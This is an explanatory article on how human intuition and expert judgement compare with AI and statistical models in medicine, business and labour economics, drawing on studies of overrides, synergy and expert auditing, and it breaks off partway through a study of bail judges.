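# Human intuition and unpredictability in work with AI

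## What intuition and unpredictability mean in work with AI

Many organisations now base decisions on both a computer model's output and a person's judgement. They often keep the person involved because they believe human judgement adds something a machine lacks, which people call intuition, experience or a capacity for the unexpected. Engineers and regulators of safety-relevant systems want behaviour they can predict, record and check afterwards, which is nearly the opposite. The two demands are hard to weigh against each other because "unpredictable" covers several things, some of which improve decisions and some of which make them worse.

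### A disagreement in an emergency room

Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was receiving an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The hospital's protocol called for a large, rapid dose of intravenous fluid, and the charge nurse told Hart to begin. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026), Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were not working well enough, so he warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs and refused the order. A physician who overheard the argument prescribed dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding volume. An earlier report, IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, says the patient got a slow infusion of fluid instead.

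Hart may have had a fact that the model lacked, though it is unclear whether the woman's dialysis was already on file. Or he may have had the same facts as the model and drawn a different conclusion about treatment. Neither report suggests that he doubted the sepsis. He objected to the fluid, which the protocol prescribed because of the model's flag. Chance may also have played a part in his refusal, since another nurse, or Hart himself on a worse night, might have given the fluid without checking further. The outcome does not settle the matter, because nobody knows what the fluid would have done to her.

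### Unpredictable to whom

A judgement is unpredictable to the extent that nobody could forecast it from the information the model has. Unpredictability therefore depends on both the person and the model, and it can change while the person stays the same. If the hospital's engineers added a dialysis field to the sepsis system, Hart's refusal would become easy to forecast.

Some notation makes this exact. Write *X* for the model's inputs and *J* for the person's judgement. The variance of *J* splits into two parts:

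Var(*J*) = Var(E[*J* | *X*]) + E[Var(*J* | *X*)]

The term Var(E[*J* | *X*]) is the variation in *J* that can be predicted from the record. The term E[Var(*J* | *X*)] is the unpredictable part, the variation that remains among cases with the same record.

Remainders of the same size can come from good decisions or bad ones, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, but 20 of them have a catheter that the record omits. Those 20 should not get fluid and the other 80 should. One nurse looks for the catheter and withholds fluid from exactly those 20. Another withholds fluid from 20 patients at random. Both nurses depart from the usual treatment a fifth of the time, with a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the model cannot predict from the records which patients either nurse will choose. The nurse who looks makes no mistakes. The nurse who picks at random will,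 on average, include only 4 of the 20 patients with catheters, and so will wrongly give fluid to 16 patients and wrongly withhold it from 16 others. That makes 32 mistakes, compared with 20 for a model that gave everyone fluid.

At least four things can fill that remainder.

- Private information: facts bearing on the outcome that the person has and the model does not. The catheter, if nobody had recorded it, is a plain case. Ziad Obermeyer, a health-policy researcher at Berkeley, gave Scientific American subtler ones, such as how patients walk and how they answer questions.
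- Noise: unwanted variation in judgements of the same case, between people or within one person. The nurse who picks at random is pure noise.
- Variety of approach: people attack the same problem by different methods. Simon (1992), in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, noted that people solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, use different strategies in identical circumstances, and that not all of these can be the best one. Variety is useful when somebody compares or combines the results. Where the shift rota determines which nurse decides alone, differences of method between nurses reach the patient as noise.
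- Deliberate randomness: someone chooses by lot on purpose. A customs office may draw lots for which bags to search, so that smugglers cannot learn the pattern, and a hospital may switch an alert on in randomly chosen wards to find out whether it helps.

A steady bias is not on the list because it is predictable. If a nurse always undertreats elderly patients, anyone who knows the patients' ages can predict who will be undertreated.

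A person's judgment usually contains both private information and noise. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) grouped emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding who looked alike to an algorithm, and found that physicians' decisions still tracked which of them went on to do badly. The physicians therefore knew something the algorithm did not. But simple cut-offs on a standard risk score gave more correct decisions overall than the physicians did. The physicians missed almost none of the dangerous cases, but to do so they admitted many patients they could have sent home.

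### Intuition as recognition

Intuition is a judgement that a person reaches quickly, by recognition, without being able to fully state the reasons for it. This idea comes from Herbert Simon, an economist, psychologist and one of the founders of AI research, who wrote that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information supplies the answer. People recognise a friend in the same way, without being able to list the features they recognised. In Simon's other example, a chess master who plays many weaker opponents at once hardly looks ahead and picks moves almost wholly by recognition, yet plays only a little worse than in a tournament.

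By Simon's account, Hart's refusal is a poor example of clinical intuition, though Scientific American's article presents it as one. Hart saw a catheter, inferred a kidney problem and explained what fluid would do. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a better example, neonatal nurses who could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive but could not at first tell researchers how. The researchers then discussed particular incidents with the nurses and identified a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A training programme for new nurses followed. Intuitive knowledge of this kind can therefore become explicit, and once someone records the cues, a model can use them too.

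A judgement can be intuitive without being unpredictable, or the reverse. For example, a chess program might predict the move a master plays instantly. Hart's refusal surprised the people around him, but he could give his reasons for it.

### When to trust an intuition

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein had long studied people such as fire commanders, who make good decisions under pressure without comparing options. They set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what the expert can observe and what happens next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback.

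The neonatal nurse meets both conditions. Infected infants show early signs, the nurse sees many infants, and a blood test or how the infant's condition develops soon shows whether the nurse's suspicion was right.

Kahneman and Klein argue that stock pickers have no stable cues to learn from, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Stock pickers get plenty of feedback from prices, but it doesn't help when there is no pattern to learn. Some will still succeed by luck and come away with an illusion of skill.

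Quick feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had intuitions about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed them by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he infected them with the typhoid he had predicted.

The conditions apply to tasks rather than to people. A financial analyst may be good at judging how a firm will do commercially but have no skill in judging whether its shares are underpriced. Feeling certain is not a reliable sign of skill, because a lucky guess and skilled recognition feel the same to the person making the judgement. An organisation deciding whose hunches to act on can therefore find better evidence in the task and the person's history with it than in the person's confidence.

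### Whether AI can have intuition

Simon thought that machines could have intuition and that some already did. He took intuition to be no more than recognising cues and retrieving what goes with them, and a program made of "if this condition holds, take this action" rules does both. Bas and Dörfler (2024) argue in *Can AI have intuition?* that AI cannot have it. They list six features of intuition on which they say scholars agree: it is rapid, independent of logic, tacit, holistic, accompanied by a sense of certainty, and spontaneous. They argue that AI has none of these in the right sense. For example, AI runs through its steps very fast, whereas intuition skips them, and AI's workings can in principle be traced, even if doing so is laborious.

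Whether AI can have intuition depends on whether the word names a function or a kind of experience. If it names a function, a neural network that spots a tumour without giving reasons easily qualifies. If it names an experience that includes doubt and certainty, accuracy on any task is irrelevant. Bas and Dörfler also put too much weight on some of the six features. They deny that AI is spontaneous because it needs a command to begin, but they accept that people can start intuiting on cue and still get a spontaneous result. The same reasoning would seem to apply to a prompted model. The answer matters little for dividing work between people and AI, because what a hospital needs to know is how often the nurse and the model are right, and on which patients.

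### Clinicians against statistical rules

Psychologists began comparing human judgment with statistical formulas long before modern AI. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the forecasts of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical models. The outcomes ranged from academic success to violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only a subset of the information the clinicians had. Grove and Meehl later described the comparison as between a formula or actuarial table and a conclusion reached "in the head". A meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues in 2000 covered 136 such comparisons. The mechanical method was more accurate in 63, the two methods were equally accurate in 65, and the clinicians were more accurate in 8.

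The clinicians had more information than the formulas but usually failed to benefit from it. Kahneman and Klein attribute much of this to inconsistency. They cite an experiment by Lewis Goldberg, who fitted a statistical model to the diagnoses of each of 29 clinicians and found that the models nearly always outperformed the clinicians they were based on. They conclude that formulas clearly do better where cues are weak, because a formula applies a weak cue the same way every time, and in highly predictable settings, where occasional lapses of attention make people less accurate. But they note that the studies in Meehl's tradition do not show clinicians missing strong, valid cues that a formula detected.

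The pattern extends beyond simple formulas. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments with generative AI and found that AI alone outperformed people alone on decision tasks, while the two performed about equally on tasks that involved creating something.

### In, on and over the loop

Engineers describe a person's role in an automated process in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data, decides and acts. A human in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors the system while it acts and can intervene. The term "human over the loop" is used more loosely for someone who sets the goals and limits and reviews the results, but takes no part in individual cases.

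With a sepsis system, a nurse who must confirm each order for fluid is in the loop. If a pump started by itself and the nurse could stop it, the nurse would be on the loop. The committee that chooses the alert's threshold and writes the protocol is over the loop. Hart was formally in the loop because he had to give the fluid, but the protocol specified what he should do before the patient arrived, and he used his judgement only by defying it. A person in the loop can also exercise little judgement because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

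### Augmentation and synergy

People often confuse two standards for whether a person and an AI work well together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines augmentation as the person with AI doing better than the person alone, and synergy as the combination doing better than either alone. Suppose a radiologist reads 70 of 100 scans correctly, an AI reads 90 correctly, and together they read 80 correctly. This is augmentation but not synergy, because together they read 10 more scans correctly than the radiologist alone but 10 fewer than the AI alone.

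Experiments have mostly had results like the radiologist's. *AutoAnalysis*, by Vaccaro and colleagues, is a review that AI agents carry out and keep up to date. It found that people with generative AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 comparisons. But the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. Results varied widely between experiments, so neither average can predict the result in a particular workplace.

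Synergy does occur. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People working alone got 55.5% right, OpenAI's GPT-4o alone got 71%, and people working with GPT-4o did better than either. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a stronger one would leave people less room to add anything on such questions. Riedl and Weidmann also use "synergy" differently, for gains that come from the joint process and that neither side's contribution explains alone. Their headline gain of 24 percentage points with GPT-4o is measured against the person alone, so in the stricter vocabulary it is augmentation.

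Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in *AutoAnalysis* came from experiments that also tested the AI by itself. The rest can show that AI helped the person, but not that the person helped the AI. This difference matters to anyone who cites such studies as a reason to keep people involved.

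## What employers and economists value in human judgement

Consultants, business schools and executives give four main reasons for keeping people in AI-assisted work. People know the context, are willing to depart from the consensus, and can take responsibility for the outcome, and customers sometimes want to deal with a person. Context and dissent are supposed to improve decisions, so anyone who records decisions and their results can test those claims. Responsibility and customer preference could matter even if the AI were always right.

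### Context and dissent

In *AI's biggest paradox comes down to what AI can't do*, Teigland (2026) argues that people define the goal, supply the context that gives information its meaning, and notice when that context changes. Teigland is a global vice chair at EY, which sells advice on introducing AI, and the article's two success stories are based on EY's own accounts.

In IMD's *Why intuition still plays a vital role in a world of AI* (2025), Heather Cairns-Lee and Eugene Sadler-Smith advise managers to use intuition when an AI's advice doesn't fit the circumstances, when its explanation is hard to interpret, and when the situation is new. A gut feeling should prompt a closer look rather than settle the matter. They also want teams to log cases where disagreeing with the AI led to a better decision. That log would omit the cases where the AI was right, so it couldn't show whether disagreeing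 helps on balance. IMD teaches executives, and the article ends by recommending Sadler-Smith's book, *Trust Your Gut*.

Their advice about new situations is hard to reconcile with Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an intuition, which include long practice in a regular environment. A crisis or a new market offers little regularity and little chance to practise. A model trained on past data may also do badly there, but that is no reason to think the executive will do better.

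Their main example, Amazon Prime, is also an example of dissent. Amazon's finance team modelled free, fast shipping and disliked the results, because customers might order many items that cost less than the postage. Jeff Bezos went ahead anyway, and the scheme succeeded. One success chosen in hindsight can't show how often executives are right when they go against financial modelling.

In Baylor University's *AI and Human Judgment* (2026), the entrepreneurship professor Peter Klein separates derived judgement, which works within goals that others have set, from original judgement, which sets the goals. He argues that AI excels at derived judgement but cannot choose the ends it serves. He also relies on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where someone can calculate the odds, and uncertainty, where nobody can. Klein's point about ends seems to be partly about authority,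 since a language model can propose a new strategy for a company but has no right to adopt one.

Virginia Leavell and Paul Leonardi studied how experts handle this kind of uncertainty at two planning organisations in the western United States, drawing on 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation. Both organisations used UrbanSim, an AI simulation of how policies will affect an area 20 years ahead. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) reports that planners at one organisation showed the public detailed 3D scenarios, and audiences came to treat the forecasts as fact and saw little need for the planners. Planners at the other limited the detail, used the model alongside other tools and kept their authority. These findings concern the planners' standing with their audiences and don't establish whose plans were better.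 Planners may limit detail to avoid giving the public false certainty, or simply to protect their jobs.

### Responsibility and the human touch

Peter Klein also argues that final decisions should rest with people who bear responsibility for the results. The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu make a similar point in their book *Messy Jobs*. *Take the messy job* (Owens, 2026) describes their example of a radiologist, who reads scans but also signs off diagnoses, answers for them, discusses treatment with patients and trains others. When someone answers for a diagnosis, the patient has a person to question or sue, which is valuable but doesn't make the diagnosis more accurate.

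Jolly (2026), who teaches management at Northwestern University's Kellogg School, tells leaders in *Is This a Job for a Human or AI?* to ask whether a task is one "whose value is that a human does it". Jolly thinks AI may end coding but not relationships. A firm could test whether a service has this kind of value by offering it with and without a person, at different prices.

Every's *After automation* argues that models respond predictably on average and people do not, so as AI takes over predictable tasks, leaders will be left with conflict, emotion and resistance to change. In this account, the leader's skill lies in dealing with the unpredictability of colleagues. The essay appeared in a series whose presenting partners include two software companies, Lovable and Notion.

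### The case for leaving intuition to machines

*Leave Intuition to the Machines*, published by another business school, INSEAD, argues for nearly the opposite division of labour. It uses Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive System 1 thinking and slow, deliberate System 2 thinking. Machine learning resembles System 1 because, after long training, it almost instantly produces answers that are hard to explain. In 2016 AlphaGo, a machine-learning program, beat Lee Sedol at Go, a game that people thought depended on human intuition. Conventional software already handles much of System 2. The article therefore assigns people a "System 3", which means switching between the two and noticing when the process itself needs to change.

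Managers choosing which projects to invest in usually start with a gut feeling that cuts the list down, then analyse what remains. The INSEAD writers would have a language model draw up the shortlist instead, since it can consider more candidates, and have software help check it. The manager would look for flaws in both the shortlist and the rules, then revise them. The writers expect people to keep their advantage at finding and fixing such flaws for some time, but admit they don't know how long. AI agents that test their own work and change method when it fails already do some of this.

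Cairns-Lee and Sadler-Smith would still start with the manager's gut feeling. The disagreement is about whether that first impression contains anything the model lacks. A manager who has met the people behind each project may know things that aren't in any file, but one who is reading the same proposals as the model probably doesn't, and will read fewer of them than the model does.

### How prediction changes the value of judgement

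*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) uses "judgement" in a narrower sense than managers do. It treats recent AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. Prediction gives information about the state of the world, ω, but a decision-maker also needs to know the payoff *u*(*x*, ω) from taking action *x* in that state. Judgement is the costly work of finding out *u*.

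A bank deciding whether to approve a card payment needs to know the chance of fraud, which a model can estimate. Unless the bank is certain whether the payment is fraudulent, it also needs to know what it would lose by approving a fraudulent payment or refusing an honest customer.

An invented example shows how the two interact. A firm is deciding whether to launch a product. Not launching earns 0. Launching earns 10 in a good market and loses either 20 or 60 in a bad one, depending on how much a failure would damage the firm's reputation. Good and bad markets are equally likely, and so are the two losses. An experienced manager can work out in advance which loss the firm faces.

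Without a prediction, knowing the size of the loss is worth nothing. Even if the loss is only 20, launching has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so the firm should stay out whatever the manager finds.

Now suppose an AI forecasts the market correctly 80% of the time. When it forecasts a bad market, the firm should still stay out. When it forecasts a good one, a firm without the manager must use the average loss of 40, and expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0 from launching. If the manager knows that the loss is 20, the firm expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 and launches. If the manager knows that it is 60, the firm expects −4 from launching and stays out. The AI forecasts a good market half the time, and the loss is 20 half the time, so the manager's knowledge is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.

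With a perfect forecast, the firm launches in every good market and never in a bad one. The size of the potential loss no longer matters, and the manager's knowledge again adds nothing.

| Accuracy of forecast | Expected payoff without the manager | Expected payoff with the manager | Value of the manager's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
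| 80% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 85% | 1.25 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Knowing how large the loss would be starts to matter when accuracy passes about 67%, because below that launching isn't worthwhile even with the smaller loss. This knowledge is most valuable at 80% accuracy and has no value by 86%, when a favourable forecast justifies launching even if the loss would be 60. Better prediction can therefore raise or lower the value of judgement, and judgement can become worthless well before prediction is perfect.

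This happens because the manager knows only how bad a failure would be. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, a firm can also use judgement to learn whether an action is worth taking. Suppose that in each of two equally likely states, a risky action either pays 10 or loses 20, with equal chances, and the firm can learn which only through judgement. A perfect forecast of the state is worth nothing by itself, because the firm still doesn't know whether the action will pay. Judgement alone is worth 2.5, since the firm acts only when the action pays in both states, which happens a quarter of the time. Judgement with a perfect forecast is worth 5. Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgement are complements in their model, meaning that each makes the other more valuable, as long as judgement isn't too difficult.

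In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) call this ability to choose the right action "payoff judgement". They add "opportunity judgement", the ability to spot something worth improving. If a worker spots an improvement with probability γ each round, stops the first time they fail to, and gains *M* from each improvement, their expected total gain is γ*M*/(1 − γ). This is *M* for a worker with γ = 0.5 and 4*M* for one with γ = 0.8, so a tool that doubles *M* benefits the second worker four times as much. Opportunity judgement therefore always complements the tool, but payoff judgement may not, because people put in less effort when they have a tool, sometimes much less.

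The 2019 model assumes that only people can judge, because AI at the time had no way to work out what people want. But in their 2025 paper, the same economists accept that generative AI supplies some of both kinds of judgement.

### When a job's last tasks gain value

Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, consider a whole job rather than one decision. They build on a 1993 theory by the economist Michael Kremer, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In an O-ring job, the quality of the product is the quality of each task multiplied together, so one task done badly spoils the whole product. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better.

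Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the mathematics. A worker divides *h* hours equally among *n* tasks, and the quality of each is *a* times the hours spent on it. If machines take over *k* tasks and do each with quality θ, output becomes

θᵏ × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a worker has ten hours and ten tasks, and *a* is 1. If the worker spends an hour on each task, the quality of each is 1, and so is output. If machines take over nine tasks at the same quality, the worker spends all ten hours on the last one and output rises to 10. Output still rises if the machines do somewhat worse work than the worker did, as long as their quality is above about 0.77.

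In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans recounts a similar argument that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made in May 2026. Amodei said that if AI automated 90% of a job, everyone would do the other 10%. For example, a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents could spend the day on strategy.

The tenfold gain generously assumes that quality rises in proportion to time and that the same worker spends the freed hours on the remaining tasks. But ten hours of thought about a legal strategy rarely make it ten times as good as one hour would. If quality rose with the square root of time, output would grow only about 3.2 times.

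When workers become more productive, a firm may need fewer of them. Imas imagines ten workers who each make one calculator a day, then learn to make ten. The firm needs only one worker if customers still want about ten calculators a day, but it may hire more if lower prices attract enough new customers. Owens reports that Garicano and colleagues found wages can also fall as people who used to do the automated task crowd into the remaining work.

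The last tasks left to people may also be the next ones that firms automate. Imas points out that a firm has more reason to spend $10 million automating a job's only remaining task than one of 20, because only then can it save the whole wage. One reader of the article concluded that workers in O-ring jobs would become more and more valuable until they suddenly lost their value. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, by Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), adds that comparative advantage may not protect a task when AI does the steps on either side of it, because a firm may leave the whole chain to AI rather than hand one step back to a person.

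Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, takes this to its limit by assuming artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all economically valuable work. As computing power expands, the economy automates every bottleneck, meaning every task essential for growth. Wages approach the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker, and labour's share of national income approaches zero. People may keep some work that growth doesn't depend on, but only because, as Fortune (2026) explains, it isn't important enough to be worth automating. In the O-ring model, by contrast, people's remaining tasks are valuable because everything else depends on them.

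### What employers pay for

Employers say they value judgement. Turner (2026), in *Job hunting?*, reports that they prefer critical thinking to AI skills in new hires because they expect critical thinkers to keep up as the technology changes. Teigland cites a World Economic Forum survey in which about seven in ten employers called analytical thinking essential. Katanich (2026), in *Human skills increasingly in demand as AI reshapes labour market, PwC finds*, draws on a report by PwC, which also sells consulting, to describe a growing premium on judgement, creativity and leadership.

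Job advertisements offer some support. LISER's *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms* (2026) covers more than 75 million vacancies in Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg. Vacancies requiring AI skills grew by 29% between 2018 and 2023, and employers increasingly asked for judgement, decision-making and leadership alongside AI skills. These data end early in the spread of generative AI. *Enhance or Eliminate?* describes research, co-written by Suraj Srinivasan of Harvard Business School, on nearly all US vacancies from 2019 to March 2025. After ChatGPT's release, postings for jobs with many repetitive tasks fell by 13%, while demand for jobs requiring more analytical, technical or creative work grew by 20%. Some of that growth may reflect demand for technical skill rather than judgement.

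An earlier OECD paper, *Artificial intelligence and the changing demand for skills in the labour market*, found that in occupations highly exposed to AI, the share of vacancies asking for at least one emotional, cognitive or digital skill had risen by 8 percentage points. But its analysis of individual establishments over time, which better isolates the effect of AI, found signs that demand for these skills was beginning to fall.

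Job advertisements are also weak evidence of what employers will pay for, because an employer can add "good judgement" to a list of requirements without offering a higher wage. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) notes that advertisements record what employers ask for when hiring, not the work people go on to do.

Wages are a better test, but the clearest figures are for AI skills. *Pay and Beyond* (2025) estimates that US vacancies requiring AI skills offered almost 30% higher pay by the end of 2025, after adjusting for industry, education, experience and location. These made up nearly 3.5% of all vacancies. Judgement is much harder to price, because almost every professional job requires some. The premium for AI skills doesn't contradict what Turner's employers say, since pay depends on how scarce a skill is as well as how useful it is.

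Earlier computerisation provides a longer record of how pay changes when machines take over part of a job. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two clerical occupations in which computers took over routine tasks. Accounting clerks' wages rose 39% while their employment fell 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell 13% while their employment grew 175%. Autor and Thompson explain the difference by the expertise the remaining work required. Accounting clerks' work became more specialised, so fewer people could do it, while more people could do inventory clerks' work. If AI leaves people with the tasks that need the most judgement, employers may pay more for judgement but employ fewer people to exercise it.

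## What experts know that a model does not

Paul Meehl found that formulas usually beat clinicians, but he also described a case in which anyone should overrule a formula. An equation gives Professor X a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Then the sociologist using the equation learns that the professor has just broken his leg. The equation doesn't account for broken legs, so the sociologist should reject the 90% estimate.

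Meehl granted part of an older objection to statistical forecasting with this case. In the 1940s the psychologist Gordon Allport had argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so. Facts about the individual can matter more than the rate for the group. But a broken leg is an unusually easy exception, because both the fact and its effect on an evening out are certain. When an interviewer feels that an applicant won't stay long in the job, both the fact and its effect are uncertain. In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions.

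### How much weight a worse forecaster deserves

An invented example shows what to do with an expert whose private information comes mixed with a good deal of noise. A model and a surgeon each forecast how many weeks patients will take to recover from an operation. The true recovery time is

*Y* = *M* + *U* + ε

where *M* is the part that the medical record predicts and the model gets right. *U* is a part that only the surgeon can see, such as how seriously a patient takes the exercises, and it has a variance of 1. The last term, ε, is luck that neither can foresee, so the calculation leaves it out.

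The surgeon forecasts *M* + *U* + *N*, where *N* is the surgeon's inconsistency, which is unrelated to *U* and has a variance of 3. The model leaves out *U*, so its mean squared error is 1. The surgeon includes *U* but adds *N*, so the surgeon's mean squared error is 3. Anyone who compared only these errors would keep the model and ignore the surgeon.

That would waste what the surgeon knows. The surgeon's departure from the model is *U* + *N*. If the hospital adds a fraction *w* of that departure to the model's forecast, the remaining error is (1 − *w*)*U* − *wN*, and its mean square is

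(1 − *w*)² + 3*w*²

This is smallest when *w* is one quarter.

| Weight on the surgeon's departure | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (model alone) | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 (simple average) | 1 |
| 1 (full override) | 3 |

If the model forecasts 10 weeks and the surgeon forecasts 14, the best forecast is 11. Averaging the two forecasts is no more accurate than using the model's alone, and letting the surgeon override the model triples the error, even though the surgeon has real information the model lacks.

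In general, the right weight is Var(*U*) / (Var(*U*) + Var(*N*)). For a broken leg there is almost no noise, so the weight is close to 1 and a full override is correct. Averaging several surgeons' forecasts would reduce the noise and raise the weight. A hospital can estimate the weight from its own records by measuring how much the model's past errors changed, on average, with the surgeon's departures from its forecasts, provided the surgeon recorded each forecast before the outcome was known.

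Many decisions are yes or no, which makes it harder to give the surgeon's forecast a weight of one quarter. Suppose the hospital books a rehabilitation bed for anyone likely to need more than 12 weeks. If the model forecasts 11 weeks, the surgeon has to forecast more than 15 to justify the bed. The surgeon's forecast should change the decision when the case is close, and rarely otherwise.

### Testing whether an expert adds anything

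The example assumes that the surgeon can see *U*. In practice nobody has a record of *U*, and the expert's accuracy doesn't show whether it exists. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two imaginary experts. Both use a fact the model has, but register only whether it is above or below average. One also uses, just as crudely, a second fact that the model lacks. Both can be much less accurate than the model, but only the expert who uses the second fact is worth consulting.

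They test for that second fact indirectly, by trying to reject the hypothesis that the expert's prediction *Ŷ* gives no further information about the outcome *Y* once someone knows the model's inputs *X*. The test has four steps.

1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as close to identical as possible.
2. Toss a coin for each pair and, on heads, swap the expert's two predictions.
3. Score the expert on the swapped data, then repeat the tossing and scoring many times.
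4. Count how often the swapped predictions do as well as the real ones or better, settling ties by chance.

If the expert has no private information, swapping the predictions for two identical cases shouldn't matter. The real predictions are then as likely to rank near the bottom of all the versions as near the top. If they beat nearly all of the swapped versions, luck is a poor explanation, and the share from the fourth step serves as the p-value. The swaps would make a nurse's predictions much less accurate if the nurse looks for a catheter, but not if the nurse picks patients at random.

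Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding who came to the emergency rooms of three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. They compared physicians' decisions about whom to admit with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for features such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. They counted an admission as correct if the patient then needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or returned to hospital within 30 days.

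| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | High-risk patients admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home, which supports a cut-off of 1. A cut-off of 7 is the most accurate, but it would have sent home 27% of the patients who went on to do badly, so a hospital wouldn't choose a rule on accuracy alone.

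The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine inputs to the score. Swapping the physicians' decisions within each pair would have made them less accurate in 42 pairs and more accurate in 2. It would have made no difference in the other 956, because the physicians had made the same decision for both patients or both had the same outcome. Fewer than one in a thousand sets of swaps did as well as the physicians' real decisions. The physicians could therefore tell apart patients whom no model using only those nine inputs could separate. With only 100 pairs, the split was 5 to 1 and the p-value was 0.061, so an organisation needs many cases to detect this kind of expertise.

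The physicians may have noticed something quite ordinary. Alur and colleagues give the example of blood thinners, which make bleeding worse but are not part of the score and may not be in a patient's record. A test against a score with nine inputs can't show that physicians would add anything to a model with a hundred. The test also assumes that the decision to admit a patient doesn't affect the outcome, but admitted patients are more likely to get an urgent procedure, which then makes the admission look right. The researchers argue that this matters less here because a specialist, rather than the emergency physician, usually decides on the procedure.

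### Finding the cases where people help

A hospital that knows physicians add something on average still doesn't know which patients to ask them about. Exact matching soon leaves too few patients in each group to compare. When Alur and colleagues grouped 2,893 of these patients by the nine inputs, they got 669 groups, most with only a few people.

In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) use cases that are indistinguishable to a whole class of models, instead of identical cases. They divide the cases into groups within which no model in the class can meaningfully predict the outcome. They then fit a simple rule in each group that predicts the outcome from the human's answer. The rule ignores the human's answers where they are uninformative.

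Suppose half the patients in a group have a disease and no model can tell which. The models' best prediction is a 50% chance for everyone, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25. If a physician correctly identifies 70% of the sick patients and 70% of the healthy ones, the hospital can predict a 70% chance for those the physician thinks are sick and 30% for the rest. This lowers the error by 0.04, to 0.21. Alur and colleagues prove that the reduction in each group is at least four times the squared covariance between the physician's answers and the truth, minus a small allowance for any predictive power the models still have within the group. The covariance here is 0.1, so the formula gives 0.04, the same as the reduction in this example.

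In a test of the method, three radiologists and eight algorithms from a public competition checked 500 chest X-rays for a partly or fully collapsed lung. The radiologists did about as well overall as the algorithms, but all eight algorithms reported a collapse in 148 patients, almost 30%. The radiologists cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of the patients in this group whose lungs were fine. The radiologists also missed between 7% and 27% of the real collapses, so whether a hospital should prefer their reading depends on how it weighs a missed collapse against a false alarm.

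For the bleeding patients, the method reduced more than 5,000 possible combinations of characteristics to seven groups, few enough for a hospital to decide for each group whether to ask for a physician's opinion.

### Overrides in courts, hiring and shops

In most workplaces, a person sees the model's recommendation and either accepts or replaces it, without calculating how much weight to give it. Three field studies measured the results of these decisions.

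*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. By law, the judges had to release most defendants while limiting pretrial misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests). An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overruled it in about 12% of the cases where it recommended release and in more than half of those where it recommended detention.

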